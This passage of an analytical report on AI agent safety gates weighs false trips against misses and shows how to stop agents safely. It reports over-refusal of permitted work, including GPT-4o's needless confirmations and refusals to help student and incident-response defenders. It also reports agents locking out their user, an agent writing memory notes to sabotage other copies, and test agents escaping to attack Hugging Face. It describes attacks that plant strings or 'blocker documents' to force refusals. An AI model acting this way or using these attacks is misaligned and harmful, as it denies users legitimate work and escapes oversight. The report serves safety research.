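| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% / 54.2% | 77.5% / 66.7% | 88.3% / 83.3% |

GPT-4o changed the most. With the safety prompt, it stopped many more hazards but completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, down from 19. With the checkpoint, it completed 22 of them. Under the safety prompt, it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given.

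A safety prompt doesn't always have this effect. GPT-5.4-mini and the two Gemini models improved on both measures with the prompt alone. The checkpoint raised Llama's safety rate by almost 37 percentage points but lowered its usability from 91.7% to 75%.

The IRR was 100% for every model under the checkpoint, because the software cannot block a call without giving a reason. At baseline, the IRR ranged from 49.2% for Llama to over 95% for Claude Opus 4.6.

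### How far to trust the checkpoint result

The safe half of the test has only 24 items, so its scores are imprecise. A score of 22 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 98%, and the lowest checkpoint score, 18 out of 24, with one from about 55% to 88%. These ranges overlap, so the test can't rank the models under the checkpoint. GPT-4o's fall from 19 to 1 is much too large to be explained by the small sample.

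Even those ranges are too narrow, because the scenarios are not independent. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian wrote 24 scenarios by hand and had a model paraphrase each one five times, so the 24 safe scenarios probably come from only four of those originals.

The checkpoint condition also changed two things at once, adding both the software and a sentence in the prompt that told the agent not to ask again if the user had already approved the action. That sentence addresses the behaviour that ruined GPT-4o's usability score. A fourth condition, with the sentence but without the software, would have shown how much of the recovery came from each.

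Some of the apparent false trips may have been reasonable. In the safe scenario that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian print as an example, the user confirms a $1,000 bonus for a named employee but doesn't give the reason that the bonus tool requires. The model that judged the baseline and safety-prompt runs had instructions to count any question as a block, so an agent that asked for the reason would have lost usability points. This may have lowered the cautious Claude models' scores in particular.

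The remaining 10% or so of misses are hard to interpret. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute them to the models' own refusals, but a model that refuses does nothing dangerous, and they write elsewhere that such a refusal satisfies the safety criterion. These statements contradict each other, so the true miss rate under the checkpoint may be lower than the table suggests.

They conclude that developers can balance safety and usability by making the approval check stricter or looser. That is plausible, but they report results for only one setting of the check.

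### Agents that may quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested a simpler gate by telling the agent that it may quit. They ran 12 models on ToolEmu's 144 cases, which are different from the 144 scenarios above. Qwen3-32B, one of the 12, also simulated the tools and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

In one case, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The baseline agent sent the money to the first one. An agent that was allowed but not required to quit noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. An agent whose prompt listed situations in which it must quit, such as being unable to rule out negative consequences, stopped and asked.

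On average, permission to quit alone raised the safety score by 0.17. The list of situations raised it by 0.39, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Results varied a lot between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and more than doubled its safety score, from 1.02 to 2.23, whereas Llama 3.1 8B quit fewer than 1% and became slightly less safe.

This experiment could not have detected how much helpfulness agents lose by quitting when they shouldn't, so the 0.03 drop doesn't show that the loss is small. All of ToolEmu's cases are risky, so the agents had no safe tasks to quit by mistake. The scoring rules also gave an agent 2 out of 3 for helpfulness if it quit a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification. None of the 12 models averaged as high as 2 under any prompt, so an agent that quit every task could have ranked first in helpfulness if the scoring model rated each quit as justified.

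Bonagiri and colleagues provide good evidence that a prompt can reduce misses, at least in models that follow it, but they don't measure false trips.

### Automatic approval in coding agents

Anthropic has published the miss and false-trip rates for an early version of Claude Code's classifier, with and without the slower check that follows its fast filter.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
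|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it, which is two-out-of-two (2oo2) voting. Requiring the second stage to agree removes most false trips but adds misses.

The 0.4% false-trip rate comes from Anthropic's own employees, whose work may differ from other people's. The 17% miss rate is more worrying but less certain, because about nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample is small because Anthropic had to wait for Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session.

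In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, which is another example of the authority gap. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic also tried a classifier that received only the agent's actions, not the user's messages. It had the lowest miss rate of the variants, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

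#### Human approval as a gate

Anthropic later compared the classifier with human reviewers in a coding study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

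The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But the result is consistent with ordinary use, where Anthropic observes that people approve 97% of permission prompts. A human approval step that misses 86% of obvious dangers is a weak gate, although Anthropic still recommends it for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

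Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of what the old one missed and missed about 2% of what the old one caught.

Neither comparison includes a false-trip rate. A classifier that blocks more attacks may also block more ordinary work, so without that rate it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from telling the two apart more accurately and how much from blocking more overall.

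#### Outside tests

An outside stress test found much higher error rates, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The testers built 128 scenarios from four routine tasks, such as cleaning up branches and restarting services, and varied how precise the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Code missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (19.8%).

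This is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because the testers deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, whereas Anthropic's cases came from real sessions. Also, only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier. Its miss rate on those was 70.3%, or about 64 misses. The other 51 or so misses were actions that skipped the classifier, because Claude Code lets some kinds of action through without a check. Even so, 70% is very high, and the false-trip rate on the same 160 actions was 31.9%, so the classifier seems to handle vague permission poorly.

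OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's restricted workspace. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in this mode than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it checks. These figures don't measure how many of the approvals or denials were mistakes.

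In tests that Anthropic commissioned and published, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of several models with hostile instructions in web pages and other content. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts without a reviewer and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the gate stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. No attack succeeded against the Claude models with Anthropic's classifier on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. A near-perfect score may be due almost entirely to the model, because such tests measure the model and the gate together.

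### Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has a different kind of gate. Classifiers screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When one trips, a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. A false trip therefore usually makes the answer somewhat worse rather than blocking it, though attackers can also exploit the substitution.

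Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes both warranted and false trips, so false trips affected less than 5% of sessions, but they could be nearly all of the trips or almost none. The average also hides large differences between users, such as a web developer and a biologist.

An anonymous outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how large. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5 through Claude Code:

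| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The total of 43 blocked questions (36%) means little by itself because it depends on how many biology questions the tester included. The breakdown by subject is more useful, although each subject has only 15 questions and the test is undated. In this setup, the user got an error message instead of an answer from the weaker model.

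The classifier was working as intended when it blocked these questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocking the giraffe question was therefore a false trip only if the gate was meant to catch dangerous biology rather than all biology.

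Anthropic has not defined false positives consistently. Its August post on biology counts harmless requests inside the classifier's safety margin as false positives, which is the relevant definition for someone asking a harmless question. Its documentation for a later version, Fable 5.1, defines them as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which could leave out harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. A company that uses this narrower definition can reduce its false-positive rate by widening what it intends to block.

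The August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. If the requests that no longer trigger a fallback were harmless, as Anthropic intended, at least that share of the earlier biology fallbacks in those tests were false trips in the broad sense. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but did not give a miss rate in its post.

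Fable 5 was withdrawn for a period after its launch. When it returned in July, Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, reported that it had a new cybersecurity classifier that might cause more false positives. Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, according to Anthropic, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

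The evidence on misses comes from other tests. Anthropic reports that outside hackers found no universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards across the board, in over 1,000 hours of trying, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. That suggests few misses on simple requests, but the result can't be combined with the 5% to give a trade-off, because the two figures come from different traffic.

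The model seems to cause few of the false refusals. In tests on topics from its usage policy, Anthropic found that the model very rarely over-refused. Opus 4.8 also refused none of the exam questions, which suggests that the separate classifiers are the main cause.

#### Safeguards that users could not detect

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic planned to make the model less effective on these requests without telling the user or switching models, for instance by modifying the prompt or the model's internal activity.

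Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objects that ordinary software companies now train small models too. A developer who gets bad advice can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction was active. Ready cites Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard affects 0.03% of developers, but argues that the share will grow as more software includes AI models.

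Anthropic apologised and promised to make the hidden safeguards visible. In the statement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said that hidden safeguards are harder to work around, so it could target them more narrowly and have very few false positives. It said visible safeguards would produce more false positives until the classifiers improved.

The explanation is reasonable, but nobody outside the company could have checked it. Users can report a false trip only if they know that a safeguard tripped. When safeguards are hidden, we would therefore expect a low rate of complaints whether false trips are rare or common.

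#### A model that reviews its own conversations

In more recent work at Anthropic, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have the model assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

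Self-assessment happens after the response has gone out, so it is a monitor rather than a gate. Its results are also compared with another classifier's, so a harmful conversation that neither flags does not count as a miss. Still, the figures give an idea of what a low-compute check on a strong model can do.

### One dangerous action in ten thousand

When dangerous actions are rare, most of a gate's trips can be false even with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a gate catches 90% of dangerous actions and stops 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are dangerous, and the gate catches 90 of them. It also stops 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions, so about 99% of its 10,089 trips are false.

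In general, if $p$ is the share of actions that are dangerous, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of trips that are false is:

$$\frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f + p\,d}$$

With the same gate, the result changes a great deal with $p$:

| Dangerous actions | Share of trips that are false |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 52% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the real figure must vary with the agent, the task and whether anyone is attacking the agent. If it is about right for Claude Code, the classifier's published false-alarm rate of 0.4% and miss rate of 17% mean that about 98% of its blocks are false. To reduce that share to half, a classifier that catches 90% of the actions it should block would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 11,000.

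The gate in the example still stops 90 of 100 dangerous actions, and 111 false trips per real catch may be worthwhile if each wastes only a few seconds. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 99 cases out of 100 will probably stop looking carefully, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts.

Benchmarks hide the problem because so many of their cases are hazardous. In the stress test of Claude Code, 56% of the actions were unauthorised, so 27 of the 49 blocks were warranted despite the high error rates. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's test, 83% of the scenarios were hazardous. Miss rates and false-trip rates can carry over from a benchmark to real use if the cases are similar, but the share of warranted trips cannot, because it also depends on how common hazards are.

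### Fifty actions in a row

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of a false trip, and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one in a task of $n$ actions is $1 - 0.996^n$. That is about 18% for 50 actions and about 87% for 500. The fast filter alone has a false-trip rate of 8.5%, so about 99% of 50-action tasks would have at least one.

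Whether a false trip makes a task fail depends on what happens next. Anthropic notes that a 0.4% false-positive rate would be a serious problem if every false positive ended the session. Claude Code's agent normally retries, so 18% is the share of tasks that are interrupted, not the share that fail. An agent that halted at the first false trip would fail all of the interrupted tasks.

Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include at least one block, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But by the same calculation, a false-trip rate of 0.4% would produce that 10% in sessions of about 26 actions, even if no agent attempted anything dangerous. Without knowing how long Gusto's sessions are and what the classifier blocked, one can't tell whether the 10% reflects dangerous actions or false trips.

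The calculation assumes that false trips are independent, but they probably cluster, because a classifier that misunderstands one step of a task is likely to misunderstand the next. With clustering, fewer tasks have a false trip, but each affected task has several. If false trips were independent, three given harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. So when Claude Code blocks three harmless actions in a row and falls back to asking the user, a single misunderstanding probably carried over from one attempt to the next, as in a common-cause failure in a plant.

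## Is stopping a safe state for an agent?

Stopping is safe for an agent that has not yet done anything, but often unsafe for one that is halfway through a job. It can be unsafe even at the start if the job is to deal with something harmful that continues without the agent.

When a plant loses power, a spring closes the shutdown valve, and the plant can stay in that state until someone works out what happened. Engineers choose this safe state before they build the plant, but usually nobody has chosen one for an agent. Ending the agent's process is the closest equivalent to cutting the power, and the state this leaves behind depends on what the agent had already done.

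### A migration stopped midway

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent schedules a job to delete the old database at midnight, emails customers a link to the new system, and starts copying. Halfway through, a safety gate trips and the agent stops.

If an agent stops halfway through a database migration, the new database has only half the records. Transactions are a partial remedy. A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all, so if the agent stops inside one, the database automatically undoes the unfinished changes. This is about as close as software comes to a spring-loaded valve that returns to a safe position when power fails. But people usually split a large migration into many transactions, and stopping doesn't undo the ones that have already finished.

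No transaction covers the emails. They are in the customers' inboxes, and the best anyone can do is send a correction.

The scheduled deletion is the most dangerous leftover. It is in the server's scheduler, so it will run at midnight whether or not the agent is running. If the agent had finished, the deletion would have removed a redundant copy, but now it will destroy the only copy of half the records. The false trip has made a harmless task destructive, yet under IEC 61508's terminology it would still count as a "safe failure".

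*The Law of Stop* sorts stops into four kinds by what they have to interrupt. An escalator needs only a button, a process plant needs a shutdown in sequence, and a railway needs a stop that works across a network. Agentic AI is the hardest case because control is distributed across a model, tools, credentials, cloud servers and human users, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another. The paper proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop at each site where someone could halt the system.

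Halting the migration cleanly therefore means closing each open item in turn, starting with the deletion because it has a deadline. Then someone has to hold any emails still in the queue and either finish the copy or undo it. Someone also has to revoke the agent's credentials, but this must come last if the clean-up relies on them.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state", but *The Law of Stop* argues that such provisions rarely specify what a safe state is. Of the forty governance instruments it surveys, seven contain binding requirements to stop. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume.

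The same study had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, of which it kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. This suggests that agents often lack a workable way to stop, not just someone with permission to stop them. However, a collection of harmful incidents is better evidence about missing stops than about needless ones.

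A stop can also be much broader than the restriction that triggers it. In June 2026, a US government order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Presumably, any agent running on Fable 5 stopped at whatever point it had reached in its task. Access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on July 1, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass that the government had cited. *The Law of Stop* points out that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely lack this kind of staged, evidence-based restart.

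### A robot that falls when the power goes

Some machines have no safe unpowered state either. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-legged robot that carries a one-inch cube between workstations in a small cell at Siemens. Barriers enclose most of the cell, and a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone passing through) guards the open side. If someone breaks the beams or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller wirelessly sends the robot a stop command.

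In a conventional machine, the last part of that chain would be a pair of electrical contactors that cut the power. This is Stop Category 0 in the machinery standards, and it is easy to certify because an unpowered arm or conveyor soon comes to rest. But a walking robot falls over without power, possibly onto the person who broke the beam. Its safe state is therefore to stand still and balance with the power on. The robot also goes into this state if the wireless link fails, and it may not move again until an operator resets it by hand.

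Ding and colleagues call the problem the fail-passive gap, since the standards assume that a machine becomes safe by going passive. To locate the gap, they examined a standard safety chain, using a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop. The sensing part has about one dangerous failure per billion hours and the logic about five. The robot's own response has no such figure. It depends on balancing software running on a computer without a safety rating, and no standard covers how a legged machine stops. So the chain could be certifiable up to the point where the stop command leaves the controller, but not beyond it.

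Agents have a similar problem, because the clean-up after a stop may depend on the agent that was stopped. In the migration, the agent has the most information about which records it copied and which jobs it scheduled. If the trip was false, the agent is working properly and will probably clean up well. If the gate tripped because someone had hijacked the agent, letting it clean up gives it more time to do damage. The people deciding whether to allow this often don't know which case they are in, so they need a way to undo the work without the agent's help, such as an outside record of what it changed.

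Whether a stop is safe also depends on when it happens. Ding and colleagues treat stopping mid-step as a separate problem, because a robot standing on one leg generally has to put the other foot down before it can stand still. They also cite research that trains a monitor to predict whether the robot can still stop safely and to intervene before it no longer can. Such a monitor gives only a probability, which is not enough for certification, but the same approach suits agents quite well. A gate that checks the whole migration before the first email goes out can stop it harmlessly, whereas halfway through, every option is bad.

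Agents are easier to stop safely than robots in one respect, because their operators have time to think unless something is scheduled or somebody is waiting. A half-copied database will be in the same state the next morning, whereas a stopped robot can fall over within about a second.

### Refused help during an attack

Some protective systems have to start something rather than shut it down. A fire pump must start when there is a fire, so staying off is not a safe state for it. The same is true of an agent that helps defend a computer network, because the attack continues if the agent refuses.

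In July 2026, an AI model refused to help Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigate a security breach. During an internal test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and some 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), published by Cisco's security research group Talos, the company's usual cloud-hosted model refused its forensic request. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights and fewer restrictions, and the switch delayed its response.

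The refusal was a false trip, since analysing the traces of a break-in harms nobody. Hugging Face still detected and stopped the intrusion, so the refusal only caused a delay. Bianco's account is second-hand and appeared a day before the detailed technical reports, which may be why it describes a single escaped model instead of hundreds of agents. That error doesn't affect the part about the refusal, but this is only one incident.

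Bianco argues that refusals like this burden only defenders. Attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse them, while most security teams use cloud services whose providers tuned the safeguards for the general public. Hugging Face could switch models at short notice because hosting them is its business, but most organisations couldn't. Bianco recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse, and either keep a fallback ready or use a model that does not refuse at all.

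The fallback seems better than doing without guardrails entirely. Bianco grants that guardrails can help keep agents in check, and a team without them loses that protection just when its agents are handling an attacker's files.

#### 2,390 requests from student defenders

The best data on how often this happens come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses 2,390 single requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Because all the requests came from defenders in a sanctioned competition, the paper treats every refusal as a mistake. It counts outright refusals, refusals softened with an explanation, and vague answers that avoided usable detail, all identified by matching patterns in the text.

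The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The rates differed even more by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off weaknesses in advance) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The two groups are different requests from students with different problems, and someone who types "payload" may well be asking for something more sensitive, although Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning.

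The words also explain only a small share of the refusals, despite the ratio of 2.72. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the requests contained such a word and that these account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so nearly nine out of ten refusals had some other cause. Another test in the same paper supports this. A classifier given only the flags for attack words and claims of authorization predicted refusals barely better than chance (0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while one given a numerical representation of the request's overall meaning reached 0.83. The models apparently reacted to the subject of a request, which for defensive work is attacks.

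The models refused 21.8% of requests that claimed the work was authorized, with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate on that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison between different requests, though models vary from run to run and would have answered some of the refused requests on a second attempt anyway. The models refused 50% of requests that had both an attack word and a claim of authorization, but that figure seems to come from about ten requests, so it doesn't show much.

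A truthful claim of authorization can backfire. Attackers often make the same claim falsely, so models may have learned to treat it as a warning sign, and a model that sees only the text cannot check whether it is true. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, recommends that authorization reach the model as a signal from the surrounding system, not as a sentence in the prompt. The same post reports that models were somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage that was already happening, but that this effect disappeared when the prompt also contained attack words or claims of authorization.

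All three models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date. The study also doesn't show how much harm the refusals did, because a student could rephrase the question or do the work by hand. Coding agents such as Claude Code look for another way after a block, so Campbell and colleagues overgeneralise when they expect autonomous agents to fare worse because an agent may fail silently and report the job as done. But a defensive agent's standing instructions will probably state that it has authority to analyse threats, and if such statements raise the refusal rate, they will do so on every retry.

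### Agents that lock out their user

In all these cases the gate only withheld help. In November 2026 a group of AI agents reportedly went further and locked a startup founder out of the company's AI system for more than 24 hours. The only source for this is the founder's cofounder, who writes as simeon_c.

simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, blames the safeguards against misuse. Developers train models to withstand determined and sophisticated attempts to extract help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In simeon_c's view, a model with that much resistance becomes something like paranoid about any neighbouring topic, and may then treat its own user as an enemy. The post recommends removing most cybersecurity safeguards, including the separate filters, and keeping the classifiers for biology.

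That is a lot to conclude from one incident. simeon_c proposes testing the idea with a series of prompts that range from nearly cybersecurity to plainly unrelated, measuring how often the agent acts against its user at each distance, and predicts a steep rise close to the forbidden topics. Another proposed experiment would vary the trained-in refusals and the outside filters separately to see which matters. Until someone runs such experiments, the explanation is a guess, and an ordinary misjudgement by the agents would fit the published facts about as well.

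hadad (2026), in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, draws a narrower lesson. An agent that refuses should stop, tell the user that it has stopped, and do nothing else. hadad gives the lockout as one example of a destructive refusal. Another is an agent that writes notes into its stored memory to keep other copies of itself from finishing the task. The provider may still ban an account or, in severe cases, notify the authorities, but those decisions belong to the provider and not to the agent.

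hadad has several reasons for the rule. One is that an agent trained to sabotage users when it judges this to be warranted may not confine the habit to the cases its developers had in mind. Another is that real criminals can run their agents in isolated virtual machines, where a lockout achieves little, so the burden would fall on ordinary users. hadad also imagines a false trip during routine maintenance at a hospital, after which the agent locks the medical records while doctors are in the middle of procedures. Nobody could easily talk it out of this, because developers train models to hold firm against persuasive objections, which a jailbreaker could also make. Outsiders could cause such lockouts on purpose, too, by planting material that makes the user look guilty.

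#### The case for more than a plain stop

hadad allows that certain very extreme cases might be exceptions, and there is a reasonable argument for taking the exceptions seriously. A plain refusal doesn't prevent the user from opening a new session and trying again, perhaps with another model. If the request is for help with a mass killing, "I can't help with that" is a weak response. Nor does a plain stop work well when many agents act together. If one of the 1,200 OpenAI agents had stopped and said so, the others could have carried on.

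Engineers also accept destructive trips when enough is at stake, as with the metal blocks that CERN puts in the beam's path if someone enters the tunnel. But they decided in advance which condition justifies that response and built a dedicated system for it, whereas the agents in the lockout apparently made up their response on the spot. An agent that locked out its user at every trip would also lock out mostly innocent users, because most trips are false where dangerous actions are rare. Reserving lockouts for extreme cases would require stronger evidence than an ordinary refusal, which would lower the share of false trips, but extreme cases are also rarer, which would raise it again.

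The opposing view is right that some dangers call for more than a plain stop, and hadad is right that the agent shouldn't be the one to decide to go further. The two positions overlap, since hadad already lets the provider ban users and call the authorities. The remaining dispute is whether any emergency is so urgent that an agent should act before a person can, and the lockout weighs against letting it do so.

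hadad's rule does need an addition for agents that stop in the middle of a job. "I have stopped" is not enough if a deletion is due at midnight. The agent also has to list what it has changed, what it has sent and what is still going to run.

### Halt, pause, roll back or finish the step

The safest way to stop depends mainly on whether the work so far has left anything half-changed, and on whether waiting makes matters worse.

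| Task | Safest response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, searching or drafting, with nothing sent or changed | Halt | There is nothing to undo |
| An action that lacks a detail or an approval, with no deadline | Pause and keep the work so far | A person can supply what is missing |
| Changes inside one system that can restore its earlier state, such as a database transaction | Roll back | The earlier state is known to work |
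| A short step that is sound before and after but not in between, such as installing an update | Finish the step, then halt | Interrupting it breaks something |
| Containing an attack or other harm already under way | Hand over to a person or another model before stopping | The harm continues during the stop |

A real job often needs more than one of these. In the migration, the operators would cancel the deletion, roll back the copy and send the customers a correction. A pause is also safe only for a while, because logins expire, other people change the same files, and scheduled jobs come due.

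An agent should not finish a step if the step itself is the danger. An agent that is sending passwords to a stranger should halt at once, whatever state that leaves the files in. If the operators suspect someone has hijacked the agent, they should halt it and have a person or a separate program do the rollback.

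## How can an attacker make an agent refuse or halt?

To induce a trip, an attacker needs only a way to get text or sound into what a safety gate checks, so what they can achieve depends mostly on where they can write. Researchers have tested several such places, so far mainly in laboratories:

| Where the attacker can write | How they might get there | What trips |
|---|---|---|
| A user's prompt template | Hacking the user's computer, or tricking the user into installing a bad template | A separate classifier or the model's own refusal |
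| Documents and web pages that the system reads | Posting a review, editing a wiki, running a website | Mostly the model's own refusal |
| A robot's audio | Playing sound nearby, or compromising the service that transcribes it | The model's decision to stop |
| Training data | Supplying or altering a dataset | The model's own refusal |

### A template on the user's computer

Most research on attacking safeguards concerns jailbreaks, which exploit a safeguard's misses. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao asked whether attackers could also exploit its false trips.

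In Zhang and colleagues' main scenario, a program on the user's computer wraps each request in a stored template before sending it to a server. The attacker can alter the template but not the server, and adds a short string that then reaches the safeguard with every request. An openly criminal sentence would trip most safeguards, but anyone who opened the file would notice it. The researchers therefore used an automated search to find short strings that tripped the safeguard without being plainly unsafe in meaning. In the "white-box" version, the attacker has a copy of the safeguard and uses its internal workings to guide the search. In the "black-box" version, the attacker sees only the safeguard's replies.

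The test requests were harmless general questions, programming tasks, maths problems and reading exercises. The gates were three generations of Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, and several chatbots that refuse requests without a separate classifier. In the white-box version, Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.8% of the harmless requests when the string was at the end of the request and 83.5% when it was at a random point. The strings averaged about 40 characters.

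The black-box attack still made Llama Guard 3 block about 85% of requests, but GPT-3.5 refused only 52.7% and GPT-4o only 15.5%. When Zhang and colleagues tried strings they had found on Llama Guard 3 against GPT-4o, it refused 0.7%. They suggest that GPT-4o resists because it reasons about the request. That explanation is doubtful, since GPT-4o doesn't work through a problem before answering as later reasoning models do. It may just be better at ignoring garbled text.

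Two existing defences against jailbreaks reduced the attack's success to about 40% at best, but they made the classifier too inaccurate to be practical. With them, it caught fewer than 30% of truly unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of ordinary ones.

The threat model is the weak point of this work, because someone who can rewrite files on a user's computer can usually do far worse than cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues reply that the attack is stealthier than shutting the program down, which is fair, because users are used to cautious chatbots and might not suspect an attack. They also point out that a compromised component of an agent system could alter what the model receives, although they didn't test any agents.

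### Documents that a system looks up

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection for documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. If outsiders can add documents to the collection, they can add one that stops the model from answering. Far more people can publish a document than can edit files on a stranger's computer, so this attack is open to more people than one that requires access to the victim's files.

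Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, use the term "blocker document" for a text that, once retrieved, makes an AI system refuse to answer a question. Their attacker can add one document, edit it repeatedly, and query the system to see how it responds. The attacker cannot see or delete other documents and doesn't know which model the system uses, but does know the exact wording of the question to block. A business owner might do this to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. A refusal suits that purpose better than a false answer because nobody can fact-check a refusal.

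The researchers tested six small open models on 100 questions from each of two public datasets, excluding those the system couldn't answer even without an attack. Blockers found by automated search stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the remaining questions, depending on the model, retrieval method and dataset. A planted instruction to refuse often worked better, succeeding up to 90% of the time, but it relies on the model following instructions in untrusted text, which developers increasingly train models not to do.

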